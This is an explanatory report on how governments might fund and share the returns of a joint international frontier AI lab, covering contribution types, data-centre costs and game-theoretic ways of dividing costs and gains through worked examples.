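# Paying for a Joint International AI Lab: Money, Computing Power and the Division of Returns

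## What members of a joint AI lab pay in and take out

A joint international AI lab is an organisation that several governments fund together and that trains frontier AI models, meaning models about as capable as the best in existence. The research group Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, adds that the governments must also meaningfully oversee the project. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) Forethought sees three main alternatives: a project run by the United States government alone, regulated private companies, and a global project under the United Nations.

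### Training and running a model

A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers find these numbers by training. They start with arbitrary values, have the model predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of fragments, then train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

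Running a model, which engineers call inference, means passing new inputs through the finished weights. A single answer costs little, but the chips must process the weights again for roughly every word they produce, and a popular model serves millions of people at once, so its operator runs many copies in parallel. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes this as an operating expense that recurs billions of times over a model's life. The cost per answer can also rise when a model uses extra computing power to write out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent improvements have come increasingly from this extra computing power and from later training stages.

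Both jobs need large data centres, for somewhat different reasons. Training spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly and therefore work best close together. Running a model involves far smaller calculations, but an enormous number of them. The research group Epoch AI tracks the resulting buildings from satellite images and permits. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest is Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI company Anthropic and can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. (Four times out of five, such an estimate lies within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.)

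The same data centers serve experiments, training and everyday use, as Epoch AI points out, and one site can handle many jobs at once. In a joint lab, this means a chip processing one member's queries is not available for training the next model.

### Why several states might share the bill

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Writing the book costs the same however many people read it, while the cost of printing grows with the number of readers, and each country can pay for its own copies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its economic case for pooling on this difference. Five states that train one model together, rather than a similar model each, pay the fixed cost of training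 once instead of five times.

The fixed cost is less of a single purchase than the comparison suggests, because a lab that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep training new models. Abecassis and colleagues themselves count several training runs, many experiments and a good number of failures in each generation of models. The equipment grows too. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. By late May 2026, the largest had the power of about 760,000, according to Epoch AI. Members would thus be signing up for a large annual bill that could rise quickly.

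Sources disagree about whether states need to pay this cost at all. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, and Abecassis and colleagues make a similar argument about cost. But Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, report that some of the people concerned think private investors may well be able to raise the money without governments. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* questions the size of the bill, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained a strong model cheaply and published the weights for anyone to use. Abecassis and colleagues reply that open models trail the best closed ones, and that their developers may stop releasing them once the models become a security concern. The growth in data centres does not settle the dispute, because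 bigger sites serve more users as well as bigger training runs.

### The five-member example

An invented project makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Five members, A to E, run a lab that costs $60 billion a year. Their economies are worth $30, $20, $5, $4 and $1 trillion, which also comes to 60, so the sums stay simple. In plain proportion to income, each member pays

payment = lab's annual cost × (member's economy ÷ all five economies together).

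For C this gives $60 billion × 5/60, or $5 billion.

| Member | Economy | Share of the bill | Annual payment | Whole lab as % of own economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 trillion | 50.0% | $30 billion | 0.2% |
| B | $20 trillion | 33.3% | $20 billion | 0.3% |
| C | $5 trillion | 8.3% | $5 billion | 1.2% |
| D | $4 trillion | 6.7% | $4 billion | 1.5% |
| E | $1 trillion | 1.7% | $1 billion | 6.0% |

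Every member pays 0.1% of its economy. The last column shows what each would pay for an identical lab of its own, which varies widely. Joining halves the cost for A, which could have paid for a lab alone. It cuts the cost for E from 6% of its economy, which few governments would consider spending on a single project, to 0.1%. A and E will negotiate with different needs, even though the formula treats them alike.

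The $60 billion is a round number, not a forecast. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre will have cost about $58 billion to build at its full planned size. But that is for a single site, while the invented lab spends $60 billion every year on chips, electricity and salaries.

### Four ways of paying in

The simplest payment is cash, which can be an assessed or a voluntary contribution. An assessed contribution is a sum that a member owes under a formula agreed in advance. The table of percentages behind it is called the scale of contributions, and the third column above is an example. A voluntary contribution is a gift that the giver can stop. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) cites the World Health Organization as a warning. Over 75% of its annual budget comes from voluntary contributions, and critics accuse it of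 focusing more on donors than on health. Assessed contributions are steadier, but Curl concedes that governments dislike recurring bills outside their direct control and are slow to agree to them.

Members can also pay in kind, with chips, computing time, buildings, staff or data. The lab values what a member provides and enters that amount, the contribution credit, in the member's account. Suppose C owes $5 billion and delivers chips. If the lab values the chips at $3 billion, C still owes $2 billion in cash. If it values them at $2 billion, C owes $3 billion, so the valuation can matter as much to C as its percentage on the scale. Computing time is also hard to value. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip running for one hour, and an hour on a new chip is worth much more than an hour on an old one.

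Equity is money that buys part of the venture. The buyer receives an investment share, a percentage of the capital that may also determine its votes and its portion of the profits, but it has no right to get its money back. Governments often pay only part of what they subscribe and promise the rest if the venture calls for it. The venture can buy chips only with the money already paid, which is called paid-in capital.

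Finally, a member can lend the lab money or guarantee loans from others. A lender expects repayment with interest, however well the models perform. A guarantor promises to repay the lender if the lab cannot. If D guarantees a $4 billion loan, it pays nothing as long as the lab repays, but may owe the full $4 billion if the lab defaults. The guarantee lets the lab borrow more cheaply, so D should get some credit for it, but less than if it had contributed $4 billion in cash.

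Curl divides the income of existing international organisations into assessed contributions, voluntary contributions and money the organisations earn themselves. These categories do not include equity and loans, which matter more for a lab that has to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment before it has anything to offer.

### Four things to take out

Computing time is the most tangible return. A usage right entitles a member to a stated share of the facility's capacity for its own researchers, companies or ministries, and the time one member uses is unavailable to the others. If the five-member lab set aside a quarter of its chips for members' own use and divided them in proportion to payment, A would receive 12.5% of the whole facility's capacity and E about 0.4%.

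Members' access to the models could range from sending questions to a model that the lab runs to holding a copy of the weights. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, so E could receive the same weights for its $1 billion as A does for $30 billion, though E would still need chips to run its copy. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founding members, who might license the models, have a central body run them on members' behalf, or release them openly, which would also make them available to states that paid nothing.

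Ownership is legal title to the lab's weights, code, data, patents, machines and buildings. It determines who may sell or alter a model, and who keeps what if the lab closes. Contracts usually separate background intellectual property, which a member brings to the project, from generated intellectual property, which the project creates. A member can have full access without owning anything.

The lab may also earn revenue from customers who pay to use its models or companies that license them. It can pay this revenue out to members, deduct it from their next dues, or spend it on more chips.

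The members can use different percentages for contributions and for each kind of benefit. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that all members could share licensing rights in some cases, while in others the benefits could be divided according to what each had contributed in cash and in kind. The five members might pay according to income, divide computing time according to need and give all members the same access to the weights.

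### Three legal and financial forms

A treaty organisation is a body that states create by agreement. Its members pay assessed contributions, which the organisation spends on its work, and anything it earns can reduce their next bill. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example in writing on joint AI labs. Its members make proportional contributions, but Curl notes that each has one vote however much it pays.

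Shareholders in a jointly owned company put in capital and receive its profits as dividends in proportion to their investment. Stargate, the American data-centre project, is a joint venture whose partners include the AI company OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. States can also hold shares in such companies.

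In a public-private partnership, governments and companies sign a contract to build or run something together. They split the cost, and the companies recover their share from fees that users or governments pay. For example, Lithuania and Poland submitted a joint proposal in July 2026 for an AI "gigafactory", the European Union's term for a very large AI computing site. Their investment depends on whether a consortium led by Polish businesses secures European funding, according to bne IntelliNews in *Lithuania and Poland to jointly develop European AI gigafactory* (2026).

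The forms can overlap. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, was founded on a treaty but also gave its members investment shares. The choice of form still affects how the lab's income is used. Suppose the five-member lab earns $6 billion and spends $60 billion in a year. As a treaty organisation, it could cut everyone's dues by a tenth, so that A pays $27 billion and E $0.9 billion. As a company, it would have no profit to distribute and would need another $54 billion from shareholders or lenders. In a partnership, the division would depend on the contract, and a company that had put in $20 billion would probably want the $6 billion before any government received a share.

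### Why the evidence is indirect

No joint lab has yet run at frontier scale. Seven states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative in December 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026), but it will not open until the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that multinational frontier AI has no direct precedent, and use CERN as a model. Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and calls them "imperfect proxies" for an AI body.

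The most obvious difference is size. The International Space Station, at the top of Curl's range, costs about $3 billion a year, a twentieth of what the five-member lab spends. Governments that accept a formula for small sums may reject it for large ones. The pace of change also differs, since a physics laboratory can use a machine for decades, while the record for the largest AI data centre rose more than ninefold in under two years.

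The remaining evidence covers separate parts of the problem. Prices and company spending show roughly what a lab would cost, and economic theory suggests which ways of dividing that cost members would have reason to accept. Treaty formulas, delivery contracts and investment deals record what states and companies have agreed to pay in. The operating rules of shared facilities and legal texts on ownership set out what they take out. Payment records and past departures show how far members kept to their agreements once the money was due. Proposals for joint AI labs deal with this exact case, but they are plans, often written by people who want such a lab built.

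## What a frontier-scale lab costs, from price and spending data

A frontier lab spends most of its money on computing. The industry prices data centres per gigawatt of power that their computing hardware can draw, and the hardware at the largest AI site can draw about one gigawatt.

### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The figures come from a model of a hypothetical site. Epoch AI assumes that a large American technology company owns the site, connects it to the public grid and fills it with one type of Nvidia server, the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Server prices come from industry analysts and building costs from a construction index. Epoch AI then spreads each purchase over its useful life, with interest, to get an annual cost of $8.5 billion.

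| Part of a one-gigawatt centre | Up front | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips | $21 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Networking | $3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Buildings, power equipment and cooling | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, site staff, taxes and water | – | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

Epoch AI gives the totals, the servers' 60% share of the yearly cost, and the factors for spreading purchases over time. The other rows are derived from those figures and are approximate, networking most of all.

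The electricity row assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average power draw of 71% of the hardware's maximum, and 14% more for cooling and other overheads. Doubling the electricity price would add only about 7% to the total. A 12% discount on the servers would save as much as getting the electricity for free.

Other estimates are mostly higher. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used satellite images and permits for 13 large American sites to estimate a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware. It also gives a total of about $30 billion per gigawatt when the gigawatt includes power for cooling, which leaves less for servers. If a treaty promised "a gigawatt" without saying whether that included cooling, cost estimates could be off by a third.

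The investment analysts Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $35 billion, with 39% of that going to AI chips, according to Techflie (2025). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Bernstein assigned about 15% to generators, transformers and backup power. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a higher estimate for data centers using Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips.

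Actual loans offer a check on the models. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces $34.5 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Together, these come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, though debt is not quite the same as full cost. A planner could reasonably use a range of $35 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

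### How long the chips last

Chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that nearly 2,200 Nvidia racks cost just over $5.6 billion, or about $2.5 million each. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the cost per chip is about $35,000, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

The yearly cost of a chip depends heavily on how long it stays useful. The standard formula for spreading a purchase over time is

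annual cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the interest rate and n the number of years. At 10% interest, a server that costs $100 comes to $40 a year if it lasts three years, $26 if it lasts five and $21 if it lasts seven. Epoch AI bases its central figure on the lifespans that the large technology companies report in their accounts, among other estimates. With a life of three years, the yearly cost of the whole centre rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion. With seven, it falls to about $7 billion.

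Chips usually still work after three years, but they lose value because newer chips do more with the same electricity, and a site with a fixed power supply has to choose which ones to run. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A lab can extend the life of older chips by moving them from training to answering queries, but only if it has enough queries to answer. Anthropic's TPU lease runs for five years. A joint lab that wants to stay at the frontier and has few outside customers should probably budget for a chip life nearer three years than seven. The loss of value also complicates the credit a member earns for delivering chips.

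### From the data centre to the whole lab

Epoch AI breaks down Anthropic's 2025 spending of about $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for computing in research and training, $2.7 billion for running models, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The figures come from press reports of projections made near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises press coverage of Anthropic's later draft prospectus, which gives $7.3 billion for computing in 2025, fairly close to Epoch AI's total for computing of $6.8 billion.

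Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares. Research computing made up 45% of Minimax's expenses in the first three quarters of 2025 and 59% of Z.ai's in the first half, compared with 42% at Anthropic. Staff made up 15% of expenses at Minimax and 23% at Z.ai. Both companies spent just over $300 million in those periods, so their accounts are better evidence of how a small lab divides its spending than of how much a frontier lab spends.

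A single training run is a small part of what a frontier lab costs, so governments that budgeted only for the run would fall far short. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD website, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years. A $500 million run would have equalled about an eighth of Anthropic's spending on research computing in 2025. Experiments and failed runs presumably accounted for most of the rest. The price of a run also leaves out the cost of having the machines available. Three months on a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $2.1 billion at Epoch AI's yearly rate, but somebody must first spend $38 billion to build it.

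If the five-member lab split its $60 billion annual budget in the same proportions as Anthropic's 2025 spending, it would put about $25 billion into research computing, $17 billion into running models and $18 billion into staff and other costs. The $42 billion for computing would cover about five gigawatts. If chips lasted only three years, however, five gigawatts would cost $65 billion a year, more than the entire budget. Buying all five gigawatts at once would require $190 billion up front, more than three years of its members' dues, so the lab would have to build in stages, lease or borrow.

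The staff share is probably too high for 2026, because computing bills have risen so quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half of the year. At that rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, before most salaries. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and nearly half of that went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. A frontier lab could therefore plausibly cost $60 billion in 2026, and that figure may be too low for 2027.

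### Beside companies and scientific organisations

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) estimates that the largest cloud and technology companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Some of this goes on leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems. The table compares this total with the invented lab and three scientific organisations: CERN, the European Space Agency, and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 33 countries are building in southern France. The figures for these three are order-of-magnitude estimates, and ITER's includes parts that members deliver in kind.

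| Spender | Yearly spending | Compared with the five-member lab |
|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies, AI capital spending, 2026 | nearly $700 billion | 12 times as much |
| Five-member lab | $60 billion | – |
| Anthropic, computing only, at the rate of late 2026 | close to $40 billion | two-thirds |
| OpenAI, all costs, 2025 | $34 billion | a little over half |
| European Space Agency | about $9 billion | one-seventh |
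| ITER | about $2 billion | one-thirtieth |
| CERN | about $1.5 billion | one-fortieth |

The lab would cost nearly five times as much as the three scientific organisations combined, but less than a tenth of what the technology companies spend. It would not have to match the companies' total, because they also serve many customers besides frontier labs. The rows are not strictly comparable, since capital spending excludes salaries and the lab's budget includes them, but the gaps are far too wide for this to matter much.

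### A rising bill and falling prices

According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's spending on computing has quadrupled each year, from $433 million in 2023, while OpenAI's has tripled each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months.

The cost of getting a fixed level of performance from AI has fallen rapidly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Costs fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster for mathematics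 (16- to 19-fold). The decline also slows over time, from about 75-fold a year when a capability is new to about 5-fold two years later.

Other methods give smaller estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models write out far more intermediate steps before they answer. Zhu's result depends considerably on which benchmarks are used.

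These results are compatible. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who wants the same score every year and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. Zhu follows prices across the whole market, where many buyers move on to better models. A ministry that uses AI to sort letters can save money as the first buyer does, but a frontier lab can't, because it keeps moving to more capable models. All three studies measure the price of running models. The cost of training one to a given level may well have fallen too, but the 13-fold figure can't be used to estimate how fast.

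### A fixed budget and a late start

Suppose the treaty fixes the lab's budget at $60 billion a year for five years. The table assumes that frontier spending starts at the same level and doubles each year. It cannot keep tripling for that long, because it would reach $4.9 trillion by the fifth year, while all AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The last column shows the price of a task that costs $100 in the first year, assuming a constant 13-fold fall each year.

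| Year | Frontier lab's bill | Treaty budget as a share of it | Cost of the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 billion | 100% | $100 |
| 2 | $120 billion | 50% | $7.70 |
| 3 | $240 billion | 25% | $0.59 |
| 4 | $480 billion | 13% | $0.05 |
| 5 | $960 billion | 6% | under $0.01 |

The later entries in the last column are too low if the price fall slows with age, as Roodman and Bye found, but the direction is clear. A budget that starts at the frontier has fallen far behind by the third year, even though it buys better chips each time. To keep up, every member's dues would have to rise from 0.1% of its economy to 1.6%, and C's payment from $5 billion to $80 billion. If the members only want AI as good as the best of the first year, dues of 0.1% would give them much more than they need to run it. They would have to decide which goal they are paying for before they could sensibly set a sum.

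A two-year delay has a similar effect. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the capability the members originally wanted would be 169 times cheaper to run by the time the lab opened, and they could perhaps buy it from someone else. A place at the frontier would cost $240 billion a year if spending had doubled annually, and $540 billion if it had tripled. The largest single site would be about eleven times as powerful as when they signed.

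Delays of this length are plausible. In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large sites, builders took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, and a treaty organisation would first have to agree on a site. The worst outcome would be to order the chips when the treaty is signed and leave them in storage, because chips with a five-year life would lose two-fifths of it before being used. If the lab delayed the purchase as well, it would at least get newer chips.

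### Whether a public buyer would pay these prices

Nearly all of these prices are for companies, most of them American and experienced at this kind of purchase. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that companies own 80% of the large AI machines in an Epoch AI study, up from 40% in 2019. Recent public purchases on a comparable scale are therefore scarce. Large buyers also negotiate private discounts that don't appear in list prices. A group of governments might get good terms because of its size, or bad ones because it must follow public procurement rules and tell suppliers its budget in advance.

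Governments with good credit can usually borrow at lower rates than a young company, which could give a public lab an advantage. In Anthropic's chip financing, most lenders receive 5.75% interest, with the chipmaker Broadcom covering much of their risk, and others receive 8.5% without that protection. Cutting the rate by one percentage point on $38 billion would save $380 million in the first year, which is small beside the price of the chips.

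Getting the chips at all may be harder than paying for them. According to Axios, even record spending does not buy enough computing to meet demand. Parekh reports that Anthropic, one of the industry's biggest customers, sought more capacity than its cloud partners would supply, and that the company says in its draft prospectus that those partners increasingly regard it as a competitor. A joint lab would approach many of the same suppliers with no record as a customer. Anthropic has also reserved capacity far ahead by committing to roughly $800 billion of computing, by Mowshowitz's (2026) count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most of its cloud contracts run for seven to ten years and cannot be cancelled. Governments whose parliaments approve spending each year would find such commitments difficult to make. Some buyers also need political permission. Chinese companies could order Nvidia's H200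 chips only after the American government agreed, in return for a 25% cut.

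## What economic theory says about sharing costs and gains

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and nobody can keep others from using it. A stable climate is a common example. Suppose for now that the five-member lab is a public good because it publishes everything, including the model weights. A member then gets the same models whether it pays or not.

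### Why members pay too little

Let the lab spend Q billion dollars a year, and let the result be worth 2k√Q to the five members together. The number k stands for how valuable the work is, and the square root means that each extra billion adds less than the one before. An extra dollar adds k/√Q of benefit, so the group should keep spending until k/√Q falls to 1. The best budget is therefore

Q = k².

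A single member sees a different sum. It receives only a fraction s of the benefit, but it pays the whole of any dollar it adds. It stops when sk/√Q falls to 1, so on its own it would fund

Q = (sk)².

For the five members, we can set k² at 60, which makes the $60 billion lab the best one, and assume that each member benefits in proportion to its economy. A receives half the benefit, so it would fund a quarter of the best level, or $15 billion. At that size, another dollar of funding is worth 67 cents to B, 17 cents to C and 3 cents to E, so none of them has a reason to contribute and A pays for everything. The lab then yields $60 billion of benefit for $15 billion, a net gain of $45 billion a year. The full-sized lab would yield $120 billion for $60 billion, a net gain of $60 billion, so the members together forgo $15 billion a year.

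*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) analyses how allies share military spending. In its example, two invented countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, both benefit from every soldier either one pays for. Once Big Atlantis has bought as much defence as it wants, Little Atlantis does best by buying none. Olson and Zeckhauser regard appeals to fairness as pointless here, because both countries are acting in their own interest.

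Olson and Zeckhauser give some of the reasons why the result is less stark in practice. A large country that has already given up a great deal for defence becomes less willing to give up more, which leaves some for the small one to provide. Members also pay more when they get a benefit of their own from it, such as work for their companies. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore reached the odd conclusion that an alliance whose members distrust each other may be better funded than a harmonious one. They found the predicted pattern in NATO's budgets, but *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, written more than twenty years later, sets out evidence against their argument.

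The smooth curve is also a doubtful assumption for an AI lab. A lab with a quarter of the money may produce no frontier model. If a lab with less than $60 billion were worthless and the others had raised $59 billion, E would pay the last billion, since the lab is worth $2 billion to it. But B, C and D would too, and each might wait for another to do it.

### Fixed shares and matching promises

Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to divide each extra dollar of cost in the same proportions as the benefit. They credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the similar idea of fixing each country's percentage and leaving the total open. If A pays 50 cents of every dollar and receives half the benefit, its costs and benefits are both half of the group's, and it wants a $60 billion lab, as do B, C, D and E. This is probably the best economic argument for assessed contributions, but it depends on each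 country's share of the cost roughly matching its share of the benefit. If E paid its 1.7% and received only 1% of the benefit, it would want a lab of under $22 billion.

Matching contributions can produce the same result. Suppose B, C, D and E together promise to add a dollar for every dollar A contributes. A then pays Q/2 and receives half the benefit, k√Q. An extra dollar of lab funding is worth k/(2√Q) to A and costs it 50 cents, so A contributes until the two are equal, at Q = k². A contributes $30 billion and the others match it, bringing the lab to $60 billion.

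The arrangement is weak because the other four gain by breaking their promise. Once A has paid its $30 billion, a lab of that size is worth about $42 billion to them even if they pay nothing. If they keep their promise, they receive $60 billion of benefit and pay $30 billion, for a net gain of $30 billion. Breaking it therefore leaves them about $12 billion better off. A is then left with a net gain of $12 billion, less than the $15 billion it would have had by building its own small lab without relying on the others. If A suspects they will break the promise, it goes back to building the small lab.

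In *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006) model two countries, Rome and Greece, contributing to a public good. The economist Joel Guttman had shown earlier that if both sides announce the rates at which they will match each other's contributions, and then contribute, they reach the best level without a central authority. Boadway and colleagues point out that this holds only if both can bind themselves, and they cite unkept aid pledges and the Kyoto climate targets as reasons for doubt. If only Rome can bind itself, it picks a matching rate that suits its own interests, and total contributions fall below the best level.

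The same thing happens in the five-member example. The other four end up with $30 billion whether they match A one-for-one or let A build alone, so A gets the whole gain from the match. If the four chose the rate, they would offer 50 cents per dollar, which produces a lab of about $34 billion, still well short of the best size. A gains even from this partial match. In the Rome and Greece model, by contrast, the country receiving the match ends up worse off because Rome stops making its direct contribution. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) also finds that matching by itself harms the recipient. A avoids this harm only because the others were not contributing any money they could withdraw.

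A promise with a threshold needs less trust. A could announce that it will pay $30 billion once the others have paid in $30 billion, and that otherwise it will build its $15 billion lab. Because A pays last, only A's promise has to be credible. Boadway and colleagues show that such an offer leads to the best level of funding, and that the division of the gain depends on what would happen if the offer failed. Suppose A could convince the others that it would build nothing if they refused. Acting together, they would then fund a $15 billion lab and be left with $15 billion, so A could make them pay up to $45 billion of the $60 billion. *Essays on Public Good Contribution*, a thesis that develops the same scheme, also has to assume that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Governments negotiating over AI would hardly know that.

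### Charging for access

If the lab keeps its model's weights private and lets only paying members query the model, access becomes a club good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods, because one person's use leaves just as much for others but the owner can shut people out. The table shows each member's yearly gain after costs in three situations. In the middle column, each member can use only a lab it has built itself.

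| Member | Open lab, A pays alone | Own lab only | Joint $60 billion lab, dues by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $15 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |
| B | $20 billion | $6.7 billion | $20 billion |
| C | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | $5 billion |
| D | $4 billion | $0.3 billion | $4 billion |
| E | $1 billion | $0.02 billion | $1 billion |

If the lab is open to non-payers, B to E gain nothing by starting to pay. If non-payers lose access, joining triples B's gain and multiplies E's by 60. Exclusion strengthens the incentive to join by making staying out much worse, not by improving the joint lab.

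In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), Buchanan observed that rich families have their own swimming pools while people with less money share one, and asked how many should share. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but adds to the crowding. A joint lab faces the same trade-off with its chips, though not with its model weights. If a sixth country pays $1 billion and uses $0.4 billion worth of chips, the first five gain by admitting it. Clubs can also charge members different prices for the same thing. According to Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, Buchanan developed his theory of clubs for this purpose, because he wanted each person to pay exactly what they were willing to pay.

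Exclusion works only while the lab has something left to withhold. If E already holds a copy of the weights, the lab can withhold the next model from E but can't take back the current one.

Other parts of the lab's output remain public goods whatever the members decide. Blomquist and colleagues argue that the computing power, money and specialists behind safety research are easy to withhold, but that the knowledge it produces tends to spread. A company can protect a technique for a while, and then others learn it. Published research of any kind is also hard to withhold. Under the earlier formula, if half the benefit of safety research goes to countries outside the lab, the members would fund only a quarter of the best level for the world, even if all five acted together. Access fees will not correct this, so the members would need to set aside part of the common budget for safety research.

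Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety work, such as testing protocols and incident reporting, can be shared without making anyone's AI more capable. But other work, including research on making models more reliable, also improves the models, so a government may want to keep it from its rivals. A lab that wants to share safety research freely would have to decide case by case what to release.

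### Dividing the gains by the Shapley value

So far each member's benefit has followed the size of its economy. Members also bring different things to a lab, some harder to replace than others. Cooperative game theory accounts for these differences by measuring what every possible group of members could achieve without the rest.

A hypothetical lab has three members. X has engineers and chips, Y has engineers but fewer chips, and Z has cheap electricity and little else. The figures are gains after costs, in billions of dollars.

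| Group | Gain |
|---|---|
| X alone | 40 |
| Y alone | 10 |
| Z alone | 0 |
| X and Y | 70 |
| X and Z | 60 |
| Y and Z | 20 |
| All three | 100 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the 100. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a player's share as its expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If the members join one at a time, each member's share is the average of what it adds on joining, taken over the six possible orders.

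| Order of joining | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| X, Z, Y | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Y, X, Z | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Y, Z, X | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Z, X, Y | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 25 | 15 |

In the first row, X arrives first and contributes 40. Y then raises the total to 70 and is credited with 30, and Z raises it to 100 and is also credited with 30. Each member's average over all orders of arrival is its Shapley value, which is 60 for X, 25 for Y and 15 for Z. Z produces nothing alone but still receives 15 because it increases the total of every group it joins.

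Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists the four conditions from which Shapley derived this rule. The shares must add up to the whole gain. Two members that contribute the same to every group must receive the same share. A member that adds nothing to any group must receive nothing. Finally, if the members run two projects, each member's share in the combined project must equal the sum of its shares in the two. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. The last has the least to do with fairness, as Serrano notes, and mostly keeps the calculation simple.

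A fair division is of little use if some members would do better by leaving, alone or together. In this example, no member or pair would. X and Y together receive 85 and could make 70 without Z. X and Z receive 75 and could make 60 without Y, and Y and Z receive 40 and could make 20 without X. Each member also gets more than it would alone. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions under which no member or group would do better by leaving. It can be large. Here, Z's share could be anything from 0 to 30, as long as the rest were divided suitably between X and Y.

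The core can also be empty, meaning that under any division of the gains, some group could do better on its own. Serrano gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where two parties hold 46 each, a third holds five, and three more hold one each. Any two of the three largest make a majority, so the Shapley value gives each of them a third, including the party with five seats. But two of them can always drop the third and take half each, and the party left out can then tempt one of the pair away with a better offer. Similarly, no formula for dividing the gains would keep three countries together if any two of them could build an equally good lab.

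### Equal gains and shares by payment

John Nash, another mathematician, approached the division as a bargain. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail, and Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. For X, Y and Z that means making

(x − 40) × (y − 10) × z

as large as possible, where x, y and z are the three shares and add up to 100. When members can pay each other in money, the answer is to give everyone its fallback and split the rest equally. The fallbacks come to 50, so each member gets a further 16.7.

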